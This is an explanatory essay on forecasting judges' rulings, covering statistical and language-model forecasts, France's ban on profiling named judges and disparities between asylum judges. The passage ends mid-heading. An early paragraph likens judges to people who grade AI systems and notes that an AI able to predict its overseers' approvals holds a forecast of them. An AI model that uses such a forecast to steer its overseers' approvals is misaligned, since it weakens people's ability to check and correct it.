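# How predicting a decision-maker's behaviour changes it: judicial analytics and the people who oversee AI

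## Forecasting judges, and how a forecast can change a ruling

Judicial analytics is the statistical analysis of court records to describe or forecast how courts or judges decide. Neal Katyal, the lawyer who argued against President Trump's tariffs before the US Supreme Court in November 2025, prepared with such a system, which he and a legal AI company had built from 25 years of the justices' questions and opinions. He says that a month before the hearing it forecast that Justice Amy Coney Barrett would ask about licence fees. He says it also forecast questions from Justices Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh, and a line of reasoning that Chief Justice John Roberts could use to vote against the tariffs. Barrett did ask about licences, and Roberts wrote the six-to-three opinion that struck the tariffs down.

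It is unclear how much the system contributed. Greil (2026), in *Some Technical Questions About SCOTUS AI*, points out that Katyal has not disclosed how many questions the system forecast, or how many of those the justices asked. Licences had already come up in an appeals court's opinion and the government's brief, and several justices pursued the subject at the hearing. A well-read colleague might have given Katyal the same warning. He nevertheless says he shaped his argument around the system's output about Roberts, one of the people who would decide the case.

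Judge profiling is judicial analytics about a named judge, and it has been a crime in France since 2019. A forecast is performative if it changes the probability of the event it forecasts. A forecast of a ruling can be performative because the judge and anyone with a stake in the case can read it, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the weather.

The same holds for any overseer, meaning a person whose task is to approve, grade, correct or stop what another agent does. People who check AI systems' work are overseers, and an AI system that can predict which outputs they will approve has a forecast of them, much as Katyal had one of Barrett. Judges make a useful comparison because they decide similar questions repeatedly, on a public record, and must be independent of the people they judge. The comparison is imperfect because judges, unlike contractors who grade chatbot answers, usually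 have secure tenure and a court of appeal above them.

### How a forecasting model works

Forecasts of judges' decisions are based on past rulings. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016; published in PLOS ONE in 2017) uses a database in which experts had coded two centuries of the Court's cases. Each row of its table represents one justice's vote in one case, and the aim is to predict whether that vote was to reverse the lower court, affirm it, or do something else. About 1,500 columns hold the features, which are the facts used to make the prediction. Some features describe the case, such as the legal issue, the type of party and the court it came from. Others describe the justice, including how often he or she had voted to reverse up to then, how far that rate was from the rest of the Court's, and how often he or she dissented.

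The software uses these rows to build a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of questions about the features, fitted to a different random sample of the data. Averaging the trees' outputs gives a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as the probability of a vote to reverse. Counting the predicted votes gives a forecast for the whole Court.

A model can do very well on the rulings it was built from by memorising them, so it has to be tested on rulings it has not seen. Katz and colleagues predicted each term's rulings with a model trained only on earlier terms. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, explains why the easier method of holding back cases at random makes a model look more accurate than it is. Cases from one term share circumstances, such as the Court's relations with the president of the day, so a model trained on half of a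 term's cases learns about conditions that also affect the other half.

The text of a judgment can also reveal the outcome. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, discusses models that reached 97 per cent accuracy or more on decisions of France's Cour de cassation. That court typically introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects an appeal and with "alors que" when it overturns the lower ruling. Software can detect this difference in the finished judgment, but that doesn't help a lawyer who needs a forecast before the judgment is written.

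The American company Pre/Dicta sells forecasts of how federal judges will rule on motions to dismiss, which are requests to throw out a case early. The legal-technology blog Dewey B Strategic reports that the company had profiled 750 judges and trained its algorithm on more than 50,000 motions, and that the software does not read the complaint. According to New Atlas, it uses the judge's decision history and biography, including net worth, political affiliation, education and the president who appointed them. The lawyer types in a case number. Ambrogi (2023) reports in *Litigation Prediction Platform Pre/Dicta Expands Into New Motion Types and Case Timelines* that the resulting screen shows the likelihood that the judge will grant the motion, next to grant rates in similar cases for that judge, for the circuit and for judges with similar biographies.

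Those grant rates describe past rulings, while the likelihood is a forecast of a future one. A judge who has sided with plaintiffs on 70 per cent of a certain kind of motion may still be nearly certain to refuse the next one. Ambrogi said in an interview for The Practice's *Data in the Court* that judicial analytics cannot predict what a judge will do in a specific instance, but Pre/Dicta sells its product on the claim that it can.

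The newest models use the text of case documents. Stiglitz started from Llama 3.1, an openly available language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on Supreme Court cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. Together with the test term, the data cover about a thousand decisions and nine thousand votes. Other language models first extracted the legal stakes from the briefs and the lower court's decision, and the pattern of each justice's questions from the hearing transcript. Stiglitz gave the model no press commentary and required its prediction at the end of the hearing.

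### How accurate the forecasts are

An accuracy figure means little unless you know how well a simple rule would have done. The modern Supreme Court mostly takes cases it suspects the lower court got wrong, so always guessing "reverse" is right well over half the time. For their two centuries of data, Katz and colleagues used a slightly more sophisticated rule, which was to guess whatever outcome was most common over the previous ten terms. Human forecasters are harder to beat. Blackman launched the prediction league FantasySCOTUS in 2009, and he recalls in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) that its best players got up to 85 per cent of cases right.

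| Forecaster | Terms | Cases correct | Votes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues' random forest | 1816–2015 | 70.2% | 71.9% |
| Most common outcome of the last ten terms | 1816–2015 | 67.5% | 66.2% |
| Stiglitz's language model | 2024 | 82% | 74% |
| Katz and colleagues' method, repeated by Stiglitz | 2024 | 75% | 68% |
| Always "reverse" | 2024 | 73% | 65% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 2024 | 76% | 81% |

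The random forest beat its baseline by less than three percentage points on cases and by almost six on votes. Katz and colleagues chose the baseline's ten-term window with hindsight, which made the baseline stronger. But their model's advantage shrank in the most recent years, under Chief Justice Roberts.

Stiglitz's 82 per cent is the highest of these figures for case outcomes, nine points above always guessing reversal. But the Court decided fewer than sixty cases that term, so nine points is about five cases, and the result could easily have differed by as much in another term. The crowd was more accurate than Stiglitz's model on votes but less accurate on cases. Feldman, who writes the newsletter Legalytics, points out that a forecaster can get most of the votes right and still miss the outcome if the errors fall on the justices who make the majority. The crowd could also read the commentary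 and wait until shortly before the decision, which Stiglitz did not allow his model to do.

A lawyer deciding whether to settle needs to know how probable an outcome is, more than which outcome is likelier. Stiglitz therefore checked whether the model was calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of the votes it gives a 70 per cent chance of reversal should be votes to reverse. The predicted and actual rates differed by about six percentage points on average. Hearing transcripts improved the forecasts a great deal for Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor and hardly at all for Justices Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Barrett. Some judges evidently reveal more during hearings than others, or at least more that a model can use.

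General-purpose chatbots can now attempt the same task without special training. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), three previous-generation models matched the court's outcome only 46 to 54 per cent of the time on cases that had divided the judges, about the rate expected from chance. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, then tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025 term. They found some of the predictions surprisingly accurate, but concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' skill. Much of the accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's ordinary ideological line-up. The models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court settled on narrow technical grounds. This weakness matters because forecasts of politically charged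 cases attract the most attention.

Pre/Dicta's figure is higher than any of these. LawNext's *New Judicial Analytics Product Predicts Motion Outcomes with Claimed 86.7% Accuracy* (2022) reported it at the product's launch. This overall rate does not show how much the product improves on always guessing a judge's more common ruling, which depends on how lopsided the judge's rulings are. Pre/Dicta's own announcement, *How Will a Federal Judge Rule on Your Motion to Dismiss?*, names two California federal judges who each deny 55 per cent of motions to dismiss in securities cases. Always guessing "denied" would be right 55 per cent of the time for them, so 86.7 per cent would be a very large improvement. For a judge who denies 85 per cent, it would be almost no improvement.

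Zambrano tested how much knowing the judge's identity adds to knowing the case, using 18,937 French appeal rulings about where children should live after their parents separate, a question on which the law leaves judges wide discretion. He trained a separate model on each of the 13 judges with the most rulings, under pseudonyms to comply with the French ban, and one general model on the other judges' rulings. The best single-judge model reached 92.85 per cent on F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and misses, while the general model reached 82.63 despite having far more data. The single-judge models also did poorly at predicting other judges' rulings, which suggests that they had captured something particular to each judge. However, Zambrano took his features from the text of the judgments, and judges write up the facts after they have decided. Some of the accuracy may come from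 that, so a lawyer making a forecast before the ruling should expect less.

### Three routes from forecast to ruling

Even an inaccurate forecast can change a ruling, but only if someone believes it and acts on it. That person may be the judge, a party to the case or someone with power over the judge.

In April 2026 Justice Sotomayor told an audience at the University of Alabama that successful AI forecasts were a bad sign for the Court, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings 'shows we're way too predictable'*. She worried that the justices "may not be stepping out of our normal thinking". A judge who takes that worry seriously might look harder at the side forecast to lose, which would make the forecast less likely to come true. Another judge might take the forecast as a sign of what colleagues expect and go along with it. Sotomayor's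 remarks don't show that a forecast has changed a vote, but they do show that a sitting justice regards forecasts as a reason to think differently. That is enough to cast doubt on whether a published forecast can be self-consistent, that is, still correct after people have reacted to it.

A forecast can change a ruling even if only the parties see it. Katyal had one when he chose his arguments. A plaintiff who has not yet filed can compare courts, and Pre/Dicta added comparisons across all federal venues in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pre/Dicta Adds Timeline, Venue, Motion Types to Predictions* (2023). The parties can also settle, in which case there is no ruling. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that when both sides can see who will win, they do better to settle and share the saved legal costs, so the cases that reach judgment are mostly uncertain ones. Better forecasts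 would let more parties see who will win. Stiglitz worries that this would keep from judgment claims that are likely to fail under current law but might have persuaded a court to change it. The judge's record would also change, because it would come from a different mix of cases, and the next model would train on that record.

The remaining way a forecast can change a ruling is through people with power over the judge. A court president who allocates cases could assign a case to another judge because of a forecast, and a ministry that controls promotions could hold a forecast against a candidate. A judge who expects this has a reason to rule differently even if nobody has yet run the software on the current case.

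Courts can also influence forecasting, because they control much of the data. Stiglitz notes that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., began naming panel judges earlier in the litigation, which makes forecasting easier, and that a court could reverse such a step. It could also issue unsigned opinions or stop publishing dissents, though the public would then know less about who decided what.

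The forecasts discussed so far are about judges. Courts also use risk scores, which estimate something about a defendant, most often the chance of a further crime, to help the judge decide. These scores can change a ruling too, but they don't predict what the judge will do. In South Korea, the Supreme Court adopted an AI roadmap in December 2025 that includes the assessment of reoffending, while researchers whose work Choi and Oh (2026) review in *Governing Adjudication with AI* have tried to predict what courts will decide. The two kinds of forecast can look alike on a judge's screen. Software that suggests a sentence based on what judges have usually imposed in similar cases is forecasting judges, even though the number appears under the defendant's name.

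## The case for banning forecasts of named judges, as France has done

In France anyone may read the judge's name on a published ruling, but it is a crime to use that name to work out how the judge tends to rule. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of 300,000 euros. The law protects court clerks and *magistrats*, a profession that includes both judges and prosecutors. The largest union of *magistrats*, the Union syndicale des magistrats (USM, 2026), reports that it won 61 per cent of the vote in the profession's latest elections.

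The fullest arguments for the ban come from people who think it does too little. The USM warned about statistics on named judges before the law passed, and asked for judges' names to be removed from published rulings. Parliament instead left the names in and made it a crime to misuse them.

### What a named statistic does to a judge

The Union syndicale des magistrats (2025) restated its case in a note to a government working group. It argues that publishing judges' names with their rulings puts an "insidious and unjustified pressure" on them, because anyone can use the names to build a statistical model that rates one presiding judge of a criminal court as softer or harsher than another. The union expects all sorts of people to press judges to change how they rule, without ever checking whether the rulings were legally correct.

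Suppose a newspaper reports that a judge acquits a third of defendants while colleagues in the same building acquit a fifth. In the next close case, the judge knows that reporters will count another acquittal. If that knowledge tips the decision, a person goes to prison so that the judge's acquittal rate looks more normal. Accurate figures would put the same pressure on the judge, so better statistics would not answer the objection. The union believes that a published record or forecast is performative, in the sense used earlier, and that its effect on rulings is bad. The union does not consider that a judge might respond by taking more care.

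The union's complaint about panels does concern accuracy. A French criminal court often sits as a panel of three, deliberates in secret and publishes no dissents. A statistic attached to the presiding judge's name measures what panels did, and the union points out that their membership changes at almost every hearing. Suppose that strict judges would acquit in 30 per cent of cases and lenient judges in 50 per cent, that each votes independently and that the majority decides. A panel with a strict president and two lenient colleagues will acquit 40 per cent of the time, while one with a lenient president and two strict colleagues will acquit 30 per cent of the time, so ranking the presidents by these rates would make the strict one look more lenient.

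This is a good reason to distrust a simple league table, but a weaker reason to distrust all statistics about judges, because the changes of membership that the union mentions help a statistician. Over hundreds of hearings a president sits with both strict and lenient colleagues, and their influence averages out. In the example, the two presidents would then appear in the right order, though the gap between them would look about half its real size. The problem remains where a judge has few cases or where the same three people always sit together.

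The USM also argues that publishing judges' names exposes them to threats and intrusion. It describes a judge who was collecting her son from school when another parent all but ordered her to justify an acquittal. While another judge was on holiday, strangers confronted her about her rulings in immigration cases. Several members use their maiden names at work to protect their children.

Open data had little to do with most of these incidents. The parent at the school had seen the judge's name in the press. The working group that received the union's note found that most threats against judges come during the trial, before any ruling goes online (Ludet, 2025, *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice*). After hearing more than 60 people, the group could confirm only one case of threats or accusations directly linked to open data, in which other holidaymakers confronted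 a judge on holiday. That case is apparently one of the union's own examples. None of the people behind these incidents needed statistics. Someone who wants to confront a judge needs only a ruling and a name, and the 2019 law leaves both online.

### How open data led to a criminal offence

Before France banned forecasts of named judges, the head of its Cour de cassation, Bertrand Louvel, wanted rulings to be easier to predict. In April 2016 he told the magazine Le Point that he hoped to see every French ruling online. He said lawyers and judges would see trends in the case law, and citizens would trust the courts more because they could better foresee decisions.

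A law of 7 October 2016 required French courts to release all their rulings, free and in electronic form. Until then, they had published those they considered interesting. According to Ludet, parliament added the provision to the bill by amendment, so nobody had studied its likely effects. The law did require an analysis, before publication, of the risk that readers could identify the people in a ruling. By July 2025 the official database, Judilibre, held about 1.3 million rulings, and the courts will eventually add close to two million a year.

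Also in 2016, Anthony Sypniewski and a developer who later published under the name pommedeterresautee built a website called Supralegem. *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, the second developer's account, describes the site as a side tool for tax work. The software recorded which court and panel had made each decision, and machine-learning models tagged the subject and the winner. Users could then search for decisions that went a particular way.

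Anyone with a database of the panel and the winner in every case can rank judges by the share of their immigration cases that the foreigner lost. The Syndicat de la juridiction administrative, a union of administrative judges, whose members hear challenges to deportation orders, complained that Supralegem had ranked judges on their immigration decisions. The union feared that judges would be labelled as for or against foreigners, that parties would demand their removal from cases, and that people would match judges' rulings to the judges' social media posts.

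It made this complaint to a justice ministry mission chaired by the law professor Loïc Cadiet, which reported in 2017 on how to carry out the open-data law. Other unions cited Supralegem too. The USM told the mission that pressure could come from the press, court management and judges' own career incentives. But the Syndicat de la magistrature, a smaller union, wanted the names kept and said that judges should not hide.

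pommedeterresautee says the developers were never trying to score judges, and told the mission that names do not improve the model. That may well be true of tax research. It is harder to square with Zambrano's later work on French family cases, in which knowing the judge appeared to improve the forecasts. If names really added nothing to a forecast, a ban on using them would cost forecasters nothing, and there would also be little for judges to fear from the forecasts.

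The mission identified the profiling of judges as a serious risk, and the two chambers of parliament then disagreed about how to prevent it. The Senate wanted to control what the courts released, and its text, as quoted by the Union syndicale des magistrats, required decisions to be published in a way that prevented "any risk" of identifying judges and clerks and any direct or indirect risk to judges' freedom of assessment. A court could hardly have met that standard without removing the names. The National Assembly's law committee returned to the government's approach of publishing the names of judges and clerks and removing those of the parties and other private individuals. A court would remove a judge's name only if publishing it threatened someone's safety or privacy.

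The Assembly's version became Article 33 of Law 2019-222 of 23 March 2019. The article left judges' names in published decisions and created the offence to make up for that.

### What the offence covers

Article L. 111-13 of the code that governs France's ordinary courts bans anyone from reusing the identity data of magistrates or clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their "real or supposed" professional practices. Article L. 10 of the administrative courts' code contains the same rule.

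Of the four verbs, "predict" covers a product like Pre/Dicta, and "compare" covers a ranking like the one that judges attributed to Supralegem. "Evaluate" would cover a star rating. "Analyse" is the broadest and would probably cover any statistic about a named judge. A table showing how often one judge grants bail is an analysis even if its compiler draws no conclusions and makes no forecasts. Judicial analytics about a whole court remains legal because it doesn't require anyone's name.

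Because the ban covers "purpose or effect", it arguably applies to a database built for tax lawyers if users can compare judges by filtering on their names, even if the developer had no interest in judges. Supralegem's co-author could not have relied on good intentions alone. But French criminal law normally requires intent, so a court would have to decide how much the developer must have known about the effect.

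The words "real or supposed" remove another possible defence, because the ban applies whether or not the profile is accurate. This fits the union's view that accurate figures also put pressure on judges. The ban also doesn't depend on publication, so a lawyer who keeps a private spreadsheet of one judge's rulings, taken from the official database, appears to commit the same offence as a company that sells the spreadsheet. It also creates a difficulty for researchers, because even a study that uses pseudonyms, as Zambrano's did, has to use judges' names at some stage to group the rulings by judge.

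The article takes its penalties from three provisions of the penal code. Article 226-18 punishes the unlawful collection of personal data and sets the five years in prison and the fine of 300,000 euros. Article 226-24 covers companies, whose maximum fine in France is five times an individual's, or 1.5 million euros here. Article 226-31 lets the court add further penalties, such as a ban on practising a profession. The data-protection authority can also impose its own sanctions.

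Members of parliament referred the law to the Constitutional Council before it took effect, and the Council upheld the ban in decision 2019-778 DC of 21 March 2019. It reasoned that parliament had meant to prevent people from using rulings to profile judges and clerks, because profiling could expose them to pressure or lead litigants to choose courts strategically, and so distort the working of justice. It also found that the ban did not distinguish unjustifiably between litigants or deprive them of a fair procedure.

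The Council accepted that profiling could be dangerous without requiring proof that it had already done harm. Its finding on equality holds as long as everybody obeys the ban, because then no litigant gains an advantage from profiling the judge. If some litigants profile judges in private and nobody catches them, they gain an advantage over those who obey.

### Six years without a known prosecution

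The justice minister set up the working group in February 2025 under Daniel Ludet, a retired judge of the Cour de cassation. Its tasks included assessing whether the 2019 arrangement was still suitable. The group heard of no prosecution for profiling judges, and Ludet infers that the offence is ineffective. According to the report, people still profile judges privately without calling it that, often starting with a web search.

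The absence of prosecutions proves little, because there would be none whether everyone obeyed the law or nobody enforced it. The report has better evidence, though it is mixed. French legal publishers and legal-technology companies do refrain from profiling judges. They told the group that losing judges' names would not affect their business, since they are already barred from exploiting them. So the ban has kept the French companies best placed to build a product like Pre/Dicta's from selling one openly.

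The law has had much less effect on everyone else. The group found no real monitoring of compliance and thought it would be difficult to organise. It also worried that foreign operators might profile French judges to destabilise the courts. Anyone in the world can download the rulings through an interface made for software, and a French prosecutor has little power over someone abroad. The report calls scoring judges "technologically trivial", and language models have made it easier since 2019. Someone who once needed two developers and a trained classifier can now ask a chatbot to sort a folder of rulings by judge and outcome.

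The other 2019 safeguard, removing a judge's name in individual cases, has also disappointed its users. The judge has to know that a ruling is about to be published, foresee the danger and apply to the president of the court. Witnesses told the group that few judges know of the procedure, that it is slow and that practice varies between courts. The USM adds that a judge who wins an appeal against a refusal may still find their name in search engine results, which are very hard to clear.

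The group proposed almost unanimously to remove the names of all judges and clerks from rulings before publication. The justice minister had said in May 2025 that he wanted this. Lawyers' names would also be removed, because the national bar council, though it opposed removing judges' names, insisted that lawyers be treated the same way. The parties would still see the judges' names in the original ruling, and others could ask for a full copy if they had a legitimate reason.

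The group's main argument is that the ban undermines the case for publishing names. In 2017 people could argue that publishing names made case law easier to understand and predict, but using them that way has been a crime since 2019. The group concluded that the names now had almost no lawful use in a bulk database, while the risks remained. It called its approach precautionary.

Its draft nevertheless kept the offence, word for word. The offence would still have a purpose, because the group also proposed a separate supply of fuller rulings, with some or all of the names left in, for publishers, researchers and other professional users who signed a contract and paid. It would restrain those users, who would hold the data that the public had lost, and it would still apply to rulings that people had already downloaded.

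### The attempt to remove the names in 2026

The government included the idea in Article 10 of a criminal justice bill it brought to the Senate on 18 March 2026. According to an explanatory note published by the Assemblée nationale, the article would have removed the names of judges, clerks and lawyers from open data and copies of rulings given to third parties. The Senate took lawyers out of the article because it considered their situation not comparable, and passed the bill in April.

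In the National Assembly, deputies from the left and the far right moved to delete the article. Houlié, who sits with the Socialists, argued in *Amendement n° 6* (2026) that removing the names would make rulings harder to understand and weaken the analysis of case law. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues, whose group includes the Communists, wrote in *Amendement n° 26* (2026) that open data serves a general interest. The Assembly adopted both amendments. The Assemblée nationale's records include another deletion amendment, signed by Jean-Philippe Tanguy and other deputies of the far-right Rassemblement national. They argued that judges rule in the name of the French people, who give them their legitimacy, and that an author with such a mandate cannot be anonymous.

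Ludet's group had started from the same principle and reached the opposite conclusion. The group reasoned that if a French ruling comes from the people as a whole, the individual who signs it matters less than in common-law countries, and readers of a database can do without the name. The principle evidently cannot settle the question, since it has been used to argue both that a ruling comes from the institution and that the person holding the mandate must answer for it.

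The 2019 law weakens Houlié's argument because it already forbids anyone to analyse case law judge by judge. Readers may understand a ruling better if they know who wrote it, but removing the names would take away little analysis that is legal today. The amendment did not change the ban, which someone who wants to protect judge-by-judge analysis should also oppose, as many of its academic critics do.

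A joint committee of both chambers met on 8 July 2026 to agree on a single text. Bergantz, Margueritte and Vérien's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (2026) records that Bergantz, speaking for the Assembly, regretted that the measure had not won a majority there. She said the senators also believed in it, and she thanked them for accepting its deletion so that the rest of the bill could pass.

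The proposal to remove judges' names did not survive, so France still publishes them and still makes it a crime to analyse them. Searching for the proposal by number can mislead, because the final law has a different Article 10. In the definitive text of 9 July, the Sénat's *Projet de loi sur la justice criminelle et le respect des victimes* (2026), Article 10 is a set of rules mostly about pre-trial detention. The bill became Law 2026-651 of 23 July 2026, according to the Ministère de la Justice's *Tableau comparatif des dispositions modifiées par la loi n° 2026-651* (2026). The legal publisher Lefebvre Dalloz's *Supplément au Code de procédure pénale 2027* (2026) also traces several changes in the detention rules to Article 10 of the new law.

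### Whether a ban works while the names stay public

The ban is most effective against the harm that the USM puts first, which is pressure on judges. A judge feels pressure from a ranking that other people can see, and a newspaper or company that publishes one gives the prosecutor evidence and can usually be found. Publishers' restraint since 2019 suggests that the threat of prosecution deters businesses with something to lose. A foreign website could still publish a ranking of French judges, and French newspapers might then report on it. The ban would also make a bad ranking harder to correct, because its wording contains no exception for doing so. A statistician in Lyon would have to analyse named judges to show that the website had ignored the composition of panels.

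A law firm that privately profiles a judge doesn't embarrass the judge or invite outside pressure, but it can use the profile to decide where to file or whether to settle. Ludet's group thought that lawyers already profile judges informally to choose a court. A ban on reuse does little to prevent this, because the data are free to download and the work leaves no public trace. The ban may even make a profile more valuable to the firm, since the other side's lawyers may be obeying the law.

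Removing judges' names from the public database would not stop a court president from tallying each judge's rulings, because court managers know who sat in which case and French judges already have access to internal databases of rulings. A criminal ban on the analysis might stop this, but it is uncertain whether the ban covers internal records, because it appears in an article about published rulings. A judge who worries mainly about promotion therefore has more to gain from a clear ban on using such analysis than from being anonymous to the public.

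The proposal to remove the names partly conceded that the ban had failed. Ludet gives the lack of prosecutions and the reach of foreign operators as reasons for removing them, and the USM says the offence does not stop people from spreading profiles on social media. Both admit that a criminal penalty cannot control what strangers do with a public file. But a country can restrict access to its files and still punish people who misuse them, and a weakness in one measure is a common reason for adding another. The publishers' evidence is also a reason not to call the ban a failure. They had already stopped using the names to profile judges, so they would lose nothing if the names disappeared.

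Removing the names would also have had limits. Copies of more than a million rulings were already in circulation. A reader can sometimes identify a judge from the court, the date and the type of case, and Ludet's report warns that software can also recognise a writing style. Zambrano's single-judge models suggest that rulings do carry traces of their author, though he was not trying to identify anyone. Removing the names would still have deterred casual users and made a complete ranking of a court's judges much harder to produce.

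Other countries limit judge profiling without making it a crime. Spain puts its higher courts' rulings online for anyone to read, but in a format that hampers bulk analysis, and reserves usable files for publishers under contract. German courts leave 99 per cent of rulings unpublished, by one estimate cited in Ludet's report, so although the few published rulings usually name the judges, nobody can compile a judge's full record from them. France chose to publish nearly all its rulings, with judges' names, in a form that software can easily analyse, so it needed a severe penalty to discourage that analysis.

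The case for the ban is weakest in its evidence of harm. The USM says the dangers it predicted in 2018 have largely come true, but its note gives no example of a judge who changed a ruling because of a statistic. Its main illustration, the presiding judge of a criminal court, concerned rulings that were not yet available as open data when the note was written. The courts were due to start releasing them by the end of 2026. It would be hard to detect a ruling changed because of a statistic, since the judge would be unlikely to admit it. The ban also makes it a crime to gather much of the evidence that could test the independence argument, such as comparisons of named judges' rulings before and after a ranking appears. The argument is still plausible as an account of how a person might behave when observed.

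## The case for publishing judges' records and forecasts

The French ban stops people from comparing named judges, but without such comparisons nobody can tell whether judges treat similar cases alike. A reader of a single asylum refusal can check whether the judge set out the facts, applied the right law and gave reasons. The refusal may pass all these tests, and so may another judge's decision to grant asylum to a person with nearly the same story. The inequality appears only when someone compares many decisions and knows which judge made each one. Appeals rarely reveal it, because an appeal court also looks at one case at a time.

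Gulati, Klein and Levi (2018), in *Evaluating Judges and Judicial Institutions*, argue that judges should face critical appraisal like all officials with substantial power. Levi had been chief judge of a federal trial court in California. They point out that people evaluate judges anyway. Some of their colleagues reject any attempt to count what judges do but are comfortable rating a judge on a few noteworthy opinions. A full count leaves less room for picking convenient examples. They concede that it is hard to agree on what to count, and they suspect that many people who can name a good judge would struggle to explain their choice. A grant rate, for example, is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of how carefully the judge listened.

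French deputies used a similar argument in 2026 against removing judges' names from published rulings. Coulomme, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement N°340*, relied on Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which gives society the right to hold every public official to account. They accepted anonymity only as an exception for safety. In the far-right amendment described earlier, *Amendement N°387*, Josserand, Allisio and colleagues (2026) added that judges differ from ordinary civil servants because they have personal discretion. Discretion is the better reason for comparing judges, because where the law leaves a choice, people have an interest in knowing how differently judges make it.

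### Telling different judges from different cases

Two judges who decide cases in the same way can have very different records if they hear different cases. Suppose judges A and B each grant asylum to half of their Chinese applicants and 15 per cent of their Haitian applicants, which is close to the American averages of 53 and 16 per cent (Dunn, Sagun and colleagues, 2017, *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*). Each hears 100 cases, but most of A's applicants are Chinese and most of B's are Haitian, so A grants asylum more often.

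| | Chinese applicants | Haitian applicants | Overall grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 40 of 80 (50%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 43% |
| Judge B | 10 of 20 (50%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 22% |
| Judge B, if more generous to both groups | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 28% |

A league table would rank A as almost twice as generous as B, although a Chinese applicant has the same chance with either judge, and so does a Haitian applicant. In the last row, B is more generous than A to both groups but still looks much stricter.

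A statistician can correct for nationality by comparing Chinese applicants only with other Chinese applicants. But court databases leave out a lot, such as whether the applicant's testimony was convincing. If a court manager sends the weakest claims to one judge, that judge will have a low grant rate even after the statistician corrects for everything in the database.

Random assignment solves this problem. If a draw decides which judge gets which case, over many cases every judge in the court receives about the same share of Haitians, strong claims and convincing witnesses. The same is true of features that nobody recorded. Differences between judges that are too large to be luck must then come from the judges, or from something that happened after the draw. In a court that grants 30 per cent of claims, even a judge with only fifty cases would usually grant between about 17 and 43 per cent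 if luck were the only difference.

Even when judges are assigned at random, applicants' later choices can distort the figures. An applicant assigned a strict judge may withdraw or move to another city. If mainly people with weak claims give up, the strict judge's recorded grant rate rises, and the published gap between judges understates the real one.

### What the asylum studies found

American immigration courts suit this kind of comparison because each judge sits alone, so the French union's complaint about panels doesn't apply, and the courts assign cases without regard to their merits. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 78,459 immigration-court decisions from January 2000 to August 2004 on applicants from fifteen countries that produce many successful claims. It compared judges in the same court on applicants of the same nationality, leaving out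 judges with fewer than fifty such cases.

| Court and applicants | One judge's grant rate | Another judge's grant rate | Court average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 88% | 30% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 96% | 67% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 81% | 36% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 84% | 52% |

These pairs are the most extreme of twenty or thirty judges, so some of the gap between them is due to luck. But luck alone cannot explain gaps this large between judges with so many cases, such as the two in Los Angeles, who had decided 117 and 118 Chinese cases.

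Courts did not assign cases entirely at random. Administrators could move cases by hand to balance the number and type each judge received, returning cases usually went back to their earlier judge, and some courts had a designated judge for unaccompanied children. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues excluded judges at two detention centres, whose cases differed from those of other judges. The remaining exceptions might shift a judge's rate by a few points, but they could hardly move it from 5 per cent to 88 per cent.

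Differences between cities are weaker evidence. Chinese applicants won 7 per cent of their cases in Atlanta and 76 per cent in Orlando, but each court hears applicants who live in its area, so they were not randomly assigned between the two cities. The figures on lawyers have a similar weakness. Applicants with a lawyer won 45.6 per cent of the time and those without one 16.3 per cent, but lawyers are not randomly assigned either, and they may prefer clients who are likely to win. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues think the gap is too wide for that to be the whole explanation, but they cannot separate the effect of the lawyer from the strength of the case as cleanly as they can the effect of the judge.

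They counted 24 of about 74 judges in New York, Los Angeles and Miami as outliers because their grant rates were more than 50 per cent above or below their own court's average. This measure is relative, so it produces more outliers where the average is low. Miami's average was 23 per cent, so a judge there with a grant rate of 38 per cent was an outlier. San Francisco's was 54 per cent, so a judge there could have had a grant rate of 80 per cent without being counted.

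Comparing decision-makers' records can also show where they disagree, precisely enough for someone to fix it. An asylum officer often decides a case before it reaches court. In one regional office, the officers mostly agreed across the main nationalities, but their grant rates for Indians ranged from 3 to 88 per cent. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suggest that the officers disagreed about how much persecution or fraud there was in Indian cases. A supervisor can address that with training and better information about India, without deciding that any particular officer is biased.

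Nobody can tell from these figures alone which judge is right. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues stressed that a judge with an unusually high grant rate may be the fair one among overly strict colleagues. They wanted the figures to prompt a closer look at how a judge works, and opposed disciplining anyone on the figures alone. The immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky feared that officials would simply fire the outliers, according to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*.

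Publication got the government's attention, but more than a decade of openness was not enough to close the gaps between judges. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, published its own judge-by-judge comparison in July 2006, and the next month the US Attorney General ordered the immigration courts' parent agency to review it, according to TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* (2017). TRAC's *Asylum Decisions Depend on Judge Assigned* (2017) reports that in the San Francisco and Newark courts, an applicant's chance of getting asylum between the 2012 and 2017 fiscal years still ranged from 3 to 90 per cent depending on the judge.

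### How early a ruling can be predicted

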